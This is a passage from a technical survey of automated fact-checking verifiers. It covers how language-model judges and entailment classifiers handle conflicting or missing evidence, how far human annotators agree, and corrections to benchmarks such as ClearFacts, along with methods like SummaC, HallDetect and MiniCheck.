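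Xu suggests that judges may avoid both labels partly because of how they are trained. If a test gives no more credit for "unknown" than for a wrong answer, a model scores higher by guessing. Xu did not test this explanation.

The remedies still differ. A better search could supply the missing evidence, whereas a judge that picks a side when the evidence conflicts already has the evidence for both. Xu concludes that no amount of extra searching can fix the second problem. That is a little too strong, since a third source might show that the newspaper had misprinted the date, though more evidence won't help if the judge ignores one side of it.

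### Recognising a conflict and ignoring it

The judges may not have noticed the conflict. To test this, Xu showed each judge the same claim and evidence in a new conversation that didn't mention verdicts. Xu asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and required the judge to quote a passage for each.

GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases (66%) where it had judged the claim supported or contradicted, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45 (62%). On claims with one-sided evidence that they had judged correctly, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively.

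Xu drew no conclusion about the other two judges because they failed a check set in advance. A judge had to recognise at least 70% of the conflicts it had itself labelled "conflicting", and these two recognised only 56% and 54%.

The question draws the judge's attention to conflict, so a yes doesn't prove that the judge had noticed it when choosing the original verdict. A second experiment tested this more directly by having each judge list the evidence for and against the claim, then give a verdict with that list in view. GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of them its list included evidence against that side. Claude Sonnet 5 picked a side on 33, and its list included opposing evidence for 23.

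Making the list helped somewhat. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of picking a side fell from 29% to 18%, Claude Sonnet 5's from 30% to 22%, and gpt-oss-120b's from 48% to 39%. Mistral Small 4 showed no clear change. But GPT-5.6 Terra also labeled more one-sided claims "conflicting", up from 9% to 20%. It made 17 fewer errors on conflicting claims and 11 more on one-sided ones, so most of its gain came from using the label more freely. gpt-oss-120b improved without mislabeling more one-sided claims this way.

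### Panels and confidence thresholds

Combining several judges is a common way to reduce errors. Xu's panel consisted of three older models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and returned the majority verdict. With the detailed prompt, the panel picked a side on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims (18.7%). Xu could examine all three votes in 27 of these cases. The judges were unanimous in 14, so voting could not change the verdict. In the other 13, two judges outvoted one that had declined to pick a side.

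A different rule returns "conflicting" if any judge does. This lowered the rate of picking a side to 10.0%, but accuracy on the one-sided claims fell from 78% to 67%. The rule is worthwhile if missing a conflict is worse than raising a false alarm.

Filtering by confidence does not work much better. The panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it picked a side on a conflicting claim and 0.93 when it was right about a one-sided claim. Accepting only verdicts with confidence of at least 0.90 reduced the rate of picking a side from 18.7% to 10.7%, but withheld many correct answers, which lowered accuracy on one-sided claims to 65%. For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, the panel returned "refuted" with confidence 0.96. The evidence refuted this claim for healthy people but added a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods.

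A judge's confidence reflects how sure it is of the side it chose, not whether the other side also has evidence. The probabilities of individual words don't help detect conflicting evidence either. In 57 cases where gpt-oss-120b picked a side, "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely words when it wrote its verdict. The prompt required a short explanation before the verdict, so the model had already settled on an answer by then.

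Xu also had a separate model divide each claim into parts and flag any part with mixed evidence. The model flagged 13 of the panel's 28 errors on conflicting claims, but it also flagged 21% of the one-sided claims. Adding these flags to confidence improved the ranking of verdicts by how likely they were to be wrong, but did not reliably improve the rule for when to accept a verdict.

### Whether the labels are right

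All these error rates are accurate only if AVeriTeC's "conflicting" labels are correct. AVeriTeC's published figure for annotator agreement covers all four labels together, so it doesn't show how reliable the "conflicting" label is.

Xu planned an independent check but completed only a trial round, in which two reviewers labelled the same 20 claims using the same written rules. One reviewer thought three claims should keep a verdict of "conflicting" and the other thought two should, but they chose none of the same claims. They agreed that the other 15 were not conflicting. A separate reading found that 9 of the 20 claims were too vague to be true or false, often because they gave no time period or used a word such as "unfair" without a standard for it.

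Twenty claims are too few to show how many of AVeriTeC's labels are wrong. But the trial does mean that the 21–48% range measures disagreement with the dataset, and some of that disagreement may be reasonable. The mask claim could be an example, since it seems refuted when read as a statement about masks in general, and the qualification about some patients hardly changes that.

The recognition results depend less on the labels. If a judge quotes evidence on both sides and still picks one, its own reading of the evidence shows that it broke its instructions, regardless of the annotator's label. Bad labels also can't easily explain the effect of the prompt, since only its wording changed, not the claims or labels.

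### Results from the shared tasks

In the 2025 AVeriTeC contest, systems had to find their own evidence and give a verdict. They could use only open-weight models on a single graphics processor and had an average of one minute per claim. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, describe a later contest that allowed proprietary models and used claims combining text and images. In both contests, a correct verdict earned credit only if the system had also found enough of the reference evidence.

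The table shows the share of test claims with each label and the best score that any system achieved on it.

| Correct label | Share of claims, 2025 | Best score, 2025 | Share of claims, 2026 | Best score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 22.2% | 27% | 13.9% | 65% |
| Refuted | 71.9% | 40% | 78.1% | 57% |
| Not enough evidence | 4.2% | 10% | 6.0% | 19% |
| Conflicting/cherry-picking | 1.7% | 6% | 2.0% | 29% |

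The scores for conflicting claims rest on very few examples. The 2025 test set had 1,000 claims, of which only 17 were conflicting, so a score of 6% means one correct answer. Five of the seven teams got none right. The 2026 set had 352 claims, of which 7 were conflicting. The winning team, HUMANE, got two of them right, and every other system got none. HUMANE got no claims right in the category for claims without enough evidence, where the organisers' simple baseline scored best.

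Some of these failures may come from the search. But Akhtar and colleagues also had people give verdicts based on the evidence the 2025 systems had found, which separates errors of judgement from errors of search. When people considered that evidence conflicting, the systems had returned "refuted" 65% of the time and "supported" 24%. When people considered it insufficient, the systems had still returned "supported" or "refuted" in 70% of cases.

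Cao and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the small number of examples and partly to the difficulty of reasoning about conflicting evidence. The scoring gives teams little reason to work on such cases, because a system that never returned "conflicting" could lose credit for at most 17 of the 1,000 claims in 2025. Some teams dropped the rare labels.

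## How far people agree on the verdicts

Developers train many verifiers on human verdicts and grade nearly all verifiers against such verdicts. Disagreement between people therefore limits how high a verifier can score. Suppose a claim about the Halden Bridge includes its opening date, and the evidence confirms only that date. Seven in ten annotators call the whole claim unverifiable, and the other three call it supported. On claims like this, no verifier could match a randomly chosen annotator more than 70% of the time.

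Researchers often report agreement as a kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa is used for three or more.

Song and colleagues had three annotators judge the same 50 claims against the same search results. All three agreed on 41 claims (82%), and two of the three agreed on another 7. Fleiss' kappa was 0.73, which is usually considered substantial agreement. When no two annotators agreed, Song and colleagues labeled the claim inconclusive, so a few of their "inconclusive" labels reflect disagreement among annotators rather than insufficient evidence.

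AVeriTeC has a single kappa of 0.619 for all four verdicts, according to Xu. A single figure can look respectable even when annotators have no shared idea of what one of the verdicts means. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 claims, and each calls 45 supported, 45 refuted and 10 conflicting. They agree on 40 of the supported claims and 40 of the refuted ones, but never on a conflicting one. They would agree on 0.45² + 0.45² + 0.10² = 41.5% of claims by chance, so Cohen's kappa is (0.80 − 0.415) / (1 − 0.415), or about 0.66.

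*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), which introduces a dataset built around ambiguous sentences, reports agreement separately for each label. Four people labelled the same 50 examples. Fleiss' kappa was 0.65 for entailment and 0.62 for contradiction, but only 0.44 for neutral, the label that corresponds to "unverifiable".

### Where the disagreements fall

A much larger set of labels has the same weakness. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) turned yes-or-no questions people had typed into a search engine into about 11,000 claims. Crowd workers then compared each claim with sections of a Wikipedia article. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.36 overall, but 0.52 for the articles' introductions.

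| Verdicts that annotators gave the same section | Number of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Supported and neutral | 20,366 |
| Refuted and neutral | 10,778 |
| Supported and refuted | 6,248 |

About five in six of these disagreements were over whether the section settled the claim, rather than whether it supported or contradicted it. Carelessness probably explains only a small share of them, because when the researchers reviewed some 12,500 pieces of work, they found that annotators had broken the guidelines in 3.2%.

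The 2021 version of the dataset used software to merge the annotators' labels into one verdict. A later release, AmbiFC, keeps the individual labels and records whether annotators felt unsure. Metropolitansky and Larson cite its agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, as 0.55 where annotators were confident and 0.21 where they weren't. In their own study, alpha fell to 0.38 on claims where at least one annotator was unsure. Asking people how sure they are is therefore an easy way to find claims on which others are likely to disagree.

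### More raters and more context

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement is only noise, in which case collecting more ratings would reveal the right answer. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five inference datasets, including SNLI, and asked 50 people to rate each pair on a sliding scale from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

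If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for each pair would scatter around a single point. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted two models to most of the ratings for each pair, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several, and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. One curve was enough for most pairs, but about 20% had a sizeable second cluster. Where the models differed, the one with several curves usually predicted the held-back ratings better, which means that new raters tended to split in the same way as the earlier ones. For example, raters split over whether "confess that", like "discover that", commits the writer to what follows.

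Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether raters disagreed because they had to imagine missing context, and found that disagreement rose when raters saw more context. They made new pairs by changing one word in a Wikipedia sentence, then showed raters the two words alone, the two sentences, or a full paragraph followed by the altered sentence. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, raters mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. When they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, more of them decided that picnicking contradicted it than stayed neutral.

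Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this result exploratory because longer texts are more tiring to judge. But tiredness should scatter ratings rather than divide them into clusters, and the paper's measure of clustering also rose between words and sentences, though it barely changed between sentences and paragraphs. At the least, the result gives no sign that longer passages make annotators agree.

### One label or a distribution

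Pavlick and Kwiatkowski conclude that a system should predict the full spread of human judgements, so that whoever uses its output can decide how to handle disagreement. An entailment classifier's probabilities don't provide that prediction. Even on pairs where the classifier BERT chose the same label as most raters, its probabilities poorly matched how the raters had divided. BERT sometimes put nearly all the probability on one label when raters disagreed, or spread it across several labels when they agreed.

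A distribution also doesn't show why people disagree. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) points out that the same split can arise in two ways. Suppose the evidence is that the Halden Bridge carried its first trains in 1932, and half the annotators accept that it "opened" that year. They may all read the claim the same way and find the inference about equally doubtful, or half may think a bridge opens when any traffic crosses it and half when the public can use it. Rewriting the claim would help only in the second case. High agreement can hide ambiguity too. In one example, 82 of 100 annotators took technological advancement to entail advancement in electronics, though plenty of technology isn't electronic.

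*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues for detecting when a claim is ambiguous and treating its different readings as equally real. A fact-checker would then report that the claim is true on one reading and unverifiable on another, which is more useful than "50% supported".

The case for a single label is strongest when people disagree because some of them are wrong. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) concerns sentences like "She began the book", where readers have to supply the missing activity, such as reading or writing. Annotators disagreed about what such sentences entail, but typically only one label was correct, so a verifier trained to reproduce their disagreement would learn their mistakes.

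A practical objection is also that three annotators per claim, as in VeriScore, are far too few to estimate a distribution. Another is that the distribution depends on whom the researchers ask and about what. In De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues' *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026), people judged statements that GPT-4o mini had drawn from short texts. The majority rejected 1.5% of the statements about social situations, but 14.9% of those from shorter, more factual texts. University students judged one set and paid crowd workers the other, so either the texts or the people could explain the gap.

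In most of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's pairs, the annotators' judgments formed a single cluster, so one label is probably adequate for most claims. It still makes sense to keep each annotator's label, because otherwise there is no record of which claims were contested.

### Correcting the benchmarks

Bad labels can change which verifier appears to be best. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, assembled 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks, each with a document, a statement and one of two labels: "attributable" (supported) or "not attributable" (everything else). They looked for bad labels in three steps:

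1. Four language models judged every item and explained their verdicts. The researchers kept the 40% of items where at least one model disagreed with the benchmark's label.
2. A further model, GPT-4o-mini, checked whether the explanations were complete, coherent and faithful to the document. This left 344 items.
3. Two people from a group of five of the authors examined each item. They recorded whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

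When neither person saw anything debatable, an item counted as mislabelled if both accepted the reasoning and as a model error if both rejected it. After a second round to catch slips, all other items counted as ambiguous. This gave 117 mislabelled items (6.7% of the total), 159 ambiguous ones (9.1%) and 68 model errors. Even though the annotators had designed the study, they initially agreed on only 52.4% of the items.

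Seo and colleagues corrected the mislabelled items and removed the ambiguous ones to make a cleaner benchmark, ClearFacts. The ambiguous items became a separate set, GrayFacts, which they sorted by the main source of ambiguity:

| Kind of ambiguity | Share of GrayFacts | What the document contains | What the statement claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual: the document is incomplete or indirect | 37.7% | A profile of a fashion photographer called Richardson | *Terry* Richardson is a famous fashion photographer |
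| Linguistic: the wording has several readings | 29.6% | A betting company's spokesperson says a tweet was a joke and "no offense was meant" | The company apologised |
| Knowledge: the inference needs outside facts | 20.1% | A table of a language's consonants includes the phonetic symbol ɲ | The language has the Spanish ñ |
| Numerical: the verdict depends on precision | 10.1% | The average American man weighs 197.9 pounds | The average is around 198 pounds |

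The remaining 2.5% fit none of these groups. Some of the examples are less ambiguous than others. Few readers would dispute that 197.9 is "around 198", but people could argue at length about whether "no offense was meant" is an apology. The verdict on the consonant example depends on the old question of how much background knowledge entailment may use, and a verifier can't get such an item right or wrong until someone has decided that.

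The true rate of bad labels in the original benchmarks could be quite different from 16%. Seo and colleagues had already used a language model to discard about 42% of the statements as vague or otherwise uncheckable. They didn't inspect the other 1,405 items, so they would have missed any wrong label that all four models also gave.

### How the ranking changed

Seo and colleagues then ranked nine verifiers, leaving out the four models that had helped find the bad labels. One of the nine was MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically to check statements against documents. The table gives macro-F1 scores for six of the nine, with ranks in brackets.

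| Verifier | Before correction | ClearFacts | GrayFacts, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 (2nd) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 (1st) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 (6th) |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 (7th) |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 (4th) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9th) | 67.2 (9th) | 13.5 (3rd) |

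Every verifier scored higher on the cleaned benchmark, but MiniCheck gained less than the others near the top and fell from second to fifth. The drop in rank overstates some of the differences, since MiniCheck is only half a point behind fourth place. Its shift relative to o1, from slightly ahead to four points behind, is more striking.

o1's score of 9.4 on GrayFacts is far below what random guessing between two labels would give, so the model must have disagreed with the benchmark labels almost every time. Seo and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks treat ambiguous cases differently, but the way the team chose the items seems a simpler explanation. They included an item in GrayFacts only if a language model had disputed its label, and o1 probably makes many of the same judgements as those models. MiniCheck, which was trained differently, would share fewer of them.

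The same selection may have affected the main ranking. The search was good at finding labels that large language models disagree with, but it could not find labels that only MiniCheck would disagree with. The annotators also read a model's reasoning before giving their own answer, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT when helpful. Some of MiniCheck's fall is probably real, because two people had to agree that a label was wrong before anyone changed it. A fairer test would have had people relabel a random sample without seeing any model's answer.

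Ambiguity also makes good verifiers disagree with each other more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same verdict on 85.3% of ClearFacts items but 69.2% of GrayFacts items.

### Worked examples in the prompt

All these language models had received instructions without examples. Seo and colleagues also tried a prompt with nine worked examples, three each for "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". Scores on ClearFacts rose for all but one of the twelve models they tested. The best, o1, went from 85.4 to 88.7, and GPT-4o went from 83.3 to 87.3. The choice of examples hardly mattered. With four other sets, GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4.

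The examples may not account for all of the improvement, because the instructions changed as well. Under the prompt without examples, the model could accept a statement if the document "strongly implied" it. Under the prompt with examples, the model had to answer "not attributable" if any information in the statement was missing from the document, which is a stricter standard.

The effect on ambiguous items was large. The table shows how often o1 called a GrayFacts statement attributable under each prompt.

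| Kind of ambiguity | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 87% | 60% |
| Linguistic | 81% | 55% |
| Knowledge | 84% | 53% |
| Numerical | 100% | 94% |

The documents and statements were the same both times, so for roughly a quarter to a third of the items in the first three groups, the verdict depended on the judging instructions in the prompt.

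## How entailment classifiers reach a verdict

An entailment classifier takes no written instructions, so it cannot be made stricter by rewording a prompt. How much support it requires depends on the labelled pairs it was trained on and the rule that converts its output into a verdict.

### From two texts to three probabilities

One widely used classifier is a version of DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder (a network that reads text but doesn't write any) with 435 million parameters. Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, used it to compare chatbot answers with reference answers. Its developers had trained it on 885,242 sentence pairs from several NLI datasets, one of them based on FEVER. A classifier of this kind works as follows:

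1. A program joins the evidence and the claim into one sequence, with a marker at the start and a separator after each text.
2. The encoder represents every word or word fragment as a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Each word can draw on every other word in both texts, so the "1934" in the evidence can affect how the network represents the "1932" in the claim.
3. A final layer produces three raw scores, for entailment, neutral and contradiction.
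4. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total.
5. A decision rule turns the probabilities into a verdict.

Suppose the evidence gives only the date of the Halden Bridge, and the raw scores for the whole claim are 1.0 for entailment, 0.9 for neutral and −0.5 for contradiction. Raising *e* to each score gives 2.72, 2.46 and 0.61, and dividing each result by their sum gives probabilities of 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10. The claim counts as supported under a rule that picks the most probable label, but not under one that requires an entailment probability above 0.5.

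A threshold of 0.5 isn't necessarily the best choice. Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*, point out that NLI models are generally not well calibrated, so a probability of 0.8 need not mean that 80% of such claims are supported. Developers therefore often try several thresholds on labelled examples and keep the best. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the small verifier of that name, reports that an older system, SummaC, had a balanced accuracy of 71.3% when its threshold was tuned separately for each dataset, but only 62.1% when the threshold was fixed at the midpoint of its range. MiniCheck's best model lost only 0.4 points. Someone checking a new kind of text usually has no labelled examples to tune on, so the fixed-threshold figures are more realistic.

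### What the classifier learns to call neutral

A classifier learns to label a pair neutral if it resembles the pairs that annotators labelled neutral. SNLI's neutral captions only add a detail to a shared scene, so training on them does little to prepare a classifier for unrelated search results or for passages that address only half of a claim. Qiu and colleagues found that a verifier can recognise one kind of missing evidence perfectly and another kind not at all.

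The choice of training pairs also affects how well a classifier transfers to new text. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) used classifiers to check whether news summaries agreed with the original articles. A large BERT-type model trained on SNLI reached a balanced accuracy of 66.6%, while a model of similar size trained on VitaminC and MultiNLI, which has more varied sources, reached 72.1%. Laban and colleagues attribute the lower score to SNLI's photo captions, which are unlike news.

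### Cutting long documents into chunks

Most training pairs consist of two sentences, but evidence can be an entire article. Laban and colleagues found that classifiers failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. Classifiers can also misjudge short documents. One that was given a whole short document and a three-sentence summary put the probability of entailment at 0.91, although the document didn't support the summary's last sentence.

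SummaC instead pairs every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary. These are the entailment probabilities for the same example:

| Document sentence | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

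The highest value in each column shows how strongly the best document sentence supports that summary sentence, so the unsupported sentence now stands out. SummaC's simpler version then averages these three values to get 0.67, which partly hides the unsupported sentence again. Taking the lowest value instead would give 0.04.

Splitting a document into smaller chunks helps some classifiers more than others. Splitting it into sentences raised the balanced accuracy of a classifier trained only on MultiNLI from 57.4% to 70.3%, but slightly lowered that of the one also trained on VitaminC, from 73.1% to 72.1%. Glover and colleagues later got 76.4% from the second classifier when they gave it up to 500 tokens of the document at once, and 75.1% when they gave it single sentences. They also warn that some other classifiers do considerably worse with long premises, so a developer has to test the one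 they plan to use.

Keeping the highest score has its own drawback, because every extra chunk is another chance for a mistake. If a classifier wrongly reports a strong contradiction for 2% of irrelevant chunks, and its mistakes are independent, then a document with 20 irrelevant chunks has a 33% chance of producing at least one false contradiction. SummaC's other version is meant to reduce this sensitivity to outliers. It sorts all the scores for a summary sentence into 50 bins and uses a small trained layer to convert the distribution into one score. This raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%.

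### Subtracting contradiction from support

HallDetect, the system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, uses several chunk sizes at once. It divides the source document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 roughly equal parts, which gives at most 31 overlapping chunks. A small language model extracts atomic claims from the text under examination, and the DeBERTa classifier compares each claim *c* with every chunk *k*. The claim's score is:

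Score(*c*) = max over *k* of P(entailment | *k*, *c*) − max over *k* of P(contradiction | *k*, *c*)

The highest support and contradiction scores can come from different chunks. In a hypothetical example, the claim is that a mayor opposed a light-rail expansion. The highest support score, 0.18, comes from a sentence about a council member who voted against the plan. The highest contradiction score, 0.86, comes from a sentence in which the mayor says the expansion would shorten commutes. The claim's overall score is 0.18 − 0.86 = −0.68.

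The subtraction gives sensible results when the evidence points one way, but it can't distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence. The table applies it to the bridge, with invented probabilities:

| Evidence | Highest entailment | Highest contradiction | Difference | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full confirmation | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.93 | Support only |
| Different date | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.85 | Contradiction only |
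| Off topic | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | Neither |
| Disagreeing sources | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | Both |

The last two rows both have a difference of 0. HallDetect treats scores near zero as a sign that the claim is unsupported, so it would label a dispute between a local history and a newspaper as an absence of evidence. The system has already calculated both maxima, so it could recover all four states in the last column by comparing each maximum with a threshold such as 0.5.

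The order of operations also matters. Glover and colleagues noticed that SummaC's published code subtracts contradiction from entailment for each pair of sentences before taking the maximum. Suppose the local history has an entailment probability of 0.80 and a contradiction probability of 0.05, and the newspaper has the reverse. The differences are 0.75 and −0.75. The maximum is 0.75, so the claim looks well supported despite the newspaper's high contradiction probability.

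In Glover and colleagues' sentence-level tests, the entailment probability alone had a balanced accuracy of 75.1%, against 69.0% after subtracting the contradiction probability. The contradiction probability may still be useful for fact-checking. Their test had only two labels, "consistent" and "inconsistent", and a news article rarely contradicts itself, whereas search results often disagree.

HallDetect also combines the claim scores into one verdict on the whole text. It subtracts their geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores) from 1 and flags the text if the result is at least 0.5. If any claim scores 0 or less, the system sets the mean to 0, which flags the text. The paper presents this as a way to catch a confident contradiction, but a document that doesn't address the claim can also trigger it, such as an off-topic one with maxima of 0.05 and 0.05.

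A tiny difference in one claim's score can therefore decide whether a text passes. Suppose nine claims score 0.9 and the source doesn't mention the tenth. If the tenth scores 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.57 and the result is 0.43, so the text passes. A score of 0 would make the result 1, and the text would fail.

### Verifiers with two labels

MiniCheck has only two labels, "supported" and "unsupported", so it avoids the question of how to combine support and contradiction. Its developers dropped the contradiction label because contradictions were rare in the ten datasets they used for testing. The best version is based on Flan-T5, a language model with 770 million parameters. It returns a score between 0 and 1 and counts the claim as supported if the score exceeds 0.5. If there are several documents, only one has to support the claim.

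The developers thought that earlier classifiers struggled with claims that contain several facts and with facts that follow only from several sentences. They therefore built training examples that require both skills:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a claim from Wikipedia into atomic facts.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact, which support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a passage that includes all these sentences. The passage and the claim form a "supported" example.
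4. GPT-4 writes another passage with one sentence missing. If a check confirms that the fact no longer follows, this passage and the claim form an "unsupported" example.

For the fact that Ada Lund designed the Halden Bridge, the two sentences might be "The county's chief engineer in 1930 designed the Halden Bridge" and "Ada Lund was the county's chief engineer in 1930". If either sentence is missing, the fact is unverifiable. The check in step 4 is necessary because 53% of the passages with a missing sentence still supported the claim.

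In a second method, GPT-4 summarises part of a news article. The developers then remove one sentence at a time from that part and check which facts in the summary still follow. The two methods produced 14,000 examples. The developers added 21,000 from ANLI, a dataset of difficult NLI pairs, and relabelled its neutral and contradiction pairs as "unsupported".

Adding this small synthetic set to the ANLI pairs raised average balanced accuracy on the ten datasets from 59.9% to 74.7%. But when three of the developers examined 80 synthetic examples, they judged only about four in five of the labels correct.

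Merging the two labels simplifies training and does no harm if the only question is whether a document supports a sentence. But MiniCheck should label the bridge claim "unsupported" whether the evidence is off topic, covers only the date or gives a different date. An editor who sees that label can't tell whether to look for a source or correct a mistake, and nobody can use such labels to count the contradicted claims in a text. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because a claim can score low either when the evidence contradicts it or when the evidence doesn't settle it.

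A possible workaround is to run the verifier again on the claim's negation. If the evidence supports "It is not the case that the Halden Bridge opened in 1932 and was designed by Ada Lund", it contradicts the original claim. This would double the computation and work only if the verifier handled negated sentences reliably.

### Three labels in the SciHal contest

SciHal 2025 was a contest for verifiers that label claims as entailment, contradiction or unverifiable. *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers took 4,592 claims from an AI research assistant's answers and paired them with the scientific abstracts the assistant had cited. They had a language model insert errors into 65% of the claims to cover every type of error.

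*Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, which takes a majority vote of three encoders, one DeBERTa-v3 and two versions of the newer ModernBERT. All three had already learned from large NLI datasets, and the team trained them further on SciHal's examples. The table gives scores on the 500 claims used for the public ranking. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for the three labels, weighting each by how common the label is.

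| Verifier | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1, instructions only | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, further trained | 0.50 |
| DeBERTa-v3, further trained on easier claims | 0.50 |
| DeBERTa-v3, further trained on disputed claims | 0.57 |
| ModernBERT, further trained on both | 0.57 |
| Majority vote of three encoders | 0.60 |

On the final test set of another 500 claims, the winner scored 0.62 and the next two teams 0.60 and 0.59. The organisers ranked systems only by this combined score, which can't show whether a system was better at finding contradictions or at recognising missing evidence. Schopf and colleagues report that their language-model judges had particularly low precision on the "unverifiable" label, so many claims they called unverifiable had a different official label.

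The scores look low partly because the test claims were unusually hard. An expert and a language model labelled every claim, and the two test sets included only the claims on which they disagreed. That probably put the prompted language models at a disadvantage, since it removed the claims on which such a model agreed with an expert.

People also found these claims hard to judge. Li and colleagues compared two experts' labels on the disputed half of the data and found a Cohen's kappa of only 0.30. If one expert's labels are treated as correct, the other's have an F1 of 0.62 for entailment, 0.53 for contradiction and 0.43 for unverifiable. A third expert settled the disagreements.

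Even the final labels were inconsistent when claims included information missing from the abstracts. Annotators sometimes called these claims unverifiable and sometimes contradicted, with nearly identical explanations. The guidelines also broadened "contradicted" to include claims that left out a critical condition. Under the definitions used here, leaving out a condition makes a claim contradicted only if the evidence shows that the broader statement is false.

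Schopf and colleagues think the encoders did well because further training let them pick up such labelling habits, whereas a judge with fixed instructions could not. If so, part of the encoders' lead came from imitating SciHal's annotators and wouldn't carry over to a dataset whose annotators had different habits. The organisers also split the data by claim rather than by question, so every question in the test sets had appeared in training. Very few test claims closely resembled training claims, but familiar questions may still have helped the trained models.

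### Cues, numbers and scattered support

A classifier can also get the right label without using the evidence. If people who write false hypotheses often use words such as "not" or "never", a classifier can learn to associate those words with contradiction, whatever the premise says. *MiniCheck* notes that human-written entailment datasets are known to contain such accidental patterns. Its own training data makes these patterns less useful by pairing the same claim with some passages that support it and others that don't, so a classifier can't determine the label from the claim's wording alone.

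Numbers are another weak point. *Verif.ai* (2024) trained two encoders on SciFact for a system that answers scientific questions with references. The encoders could reason about negation, but neither coped well when a number in the claim differed slightly from the one in the abstract. They also had trouble with contradictions that depended on only a few words. These are observations from individual examples, not measured error rates, but they matter for claims like the bridge example, because "The Halden Bridge opened in 1932" and "The Halden Bridge opened in 1934" differ by a single digit.

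A simple text comparison can help with exact details. Balamurali and Cheng combined the classifier's entailment probability with a check of whether the reference answer appeared word for word in the chatbot's answer, which raised accuracy from 83.6% to 84.5%. In fact-checking, a similar check could compare the years in the claim and the evidence, though it would still have to establish that both years refer to the same event.

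Keeping the highest chunk score fails when the support is scattered, because no single chunk entails the claim. For example, the claim that the bridge's designer turned 40 in the year it opened may depend on a birth year in one chunk and an opening year in another. A chunk boundary can also separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. "It opened in 1934" might then seem to contradict a claim about the Halden Bridge, even if "it" was a railway station.

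HallDetect includes the whole document as one of its chunks, which should help, but the classifier cuts off text that exceeds its input limit. Glover and colleagues instead scored each document sentence separately, joined the highest-scoring ones into a new premise, and ran the classifier again. Balanced accuracy rose from 75.1% to 76.1%. The new premise can include both the date and the designer if both sentences score well on their own, but this method could easily miss a necessary sentence such as "The engineer Ada Lund was born in 1892", which by itself gives hardly any support to a claim about a bridge.

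Training on multi-sentence examples helps classifiers recognize support that lies within one chunk. In *MiniCheck*'s tests on held-out synthetic examples, models trained on 7,000 of its synthetic examples did better than one trained on 163,000 ANLI pairs, even when the test examples were generated by a different method from the training examples. But MiniCheck judges each document separately, and *MiniCheck* acknowledges that its benchmark doesn't require combining evidence from different documents.

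## How language-model judges reach a verdict

Unlike an entailment classifier, a language-model judge takes its standard of proof from written instructions, so a developer can change that standard by editing a sentence. Two judges that use the same labels may therefore define them differently. Some systems also pass the judge's reply through a program that can overrule it, so the user may see a different verdict from the one the judge gave.

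### One judge call, step by step

A typical call goes like this:

1. The prompt defines each label, sometimes with worked examples.
2. A program inserts the claim, or a batch of claims about one subject.
3. It adds the evidence, up to a fixed limit. Pavlíček and colleagues allow at most eight passages and 16,000 characters.
4. The model may write out its reasoning.
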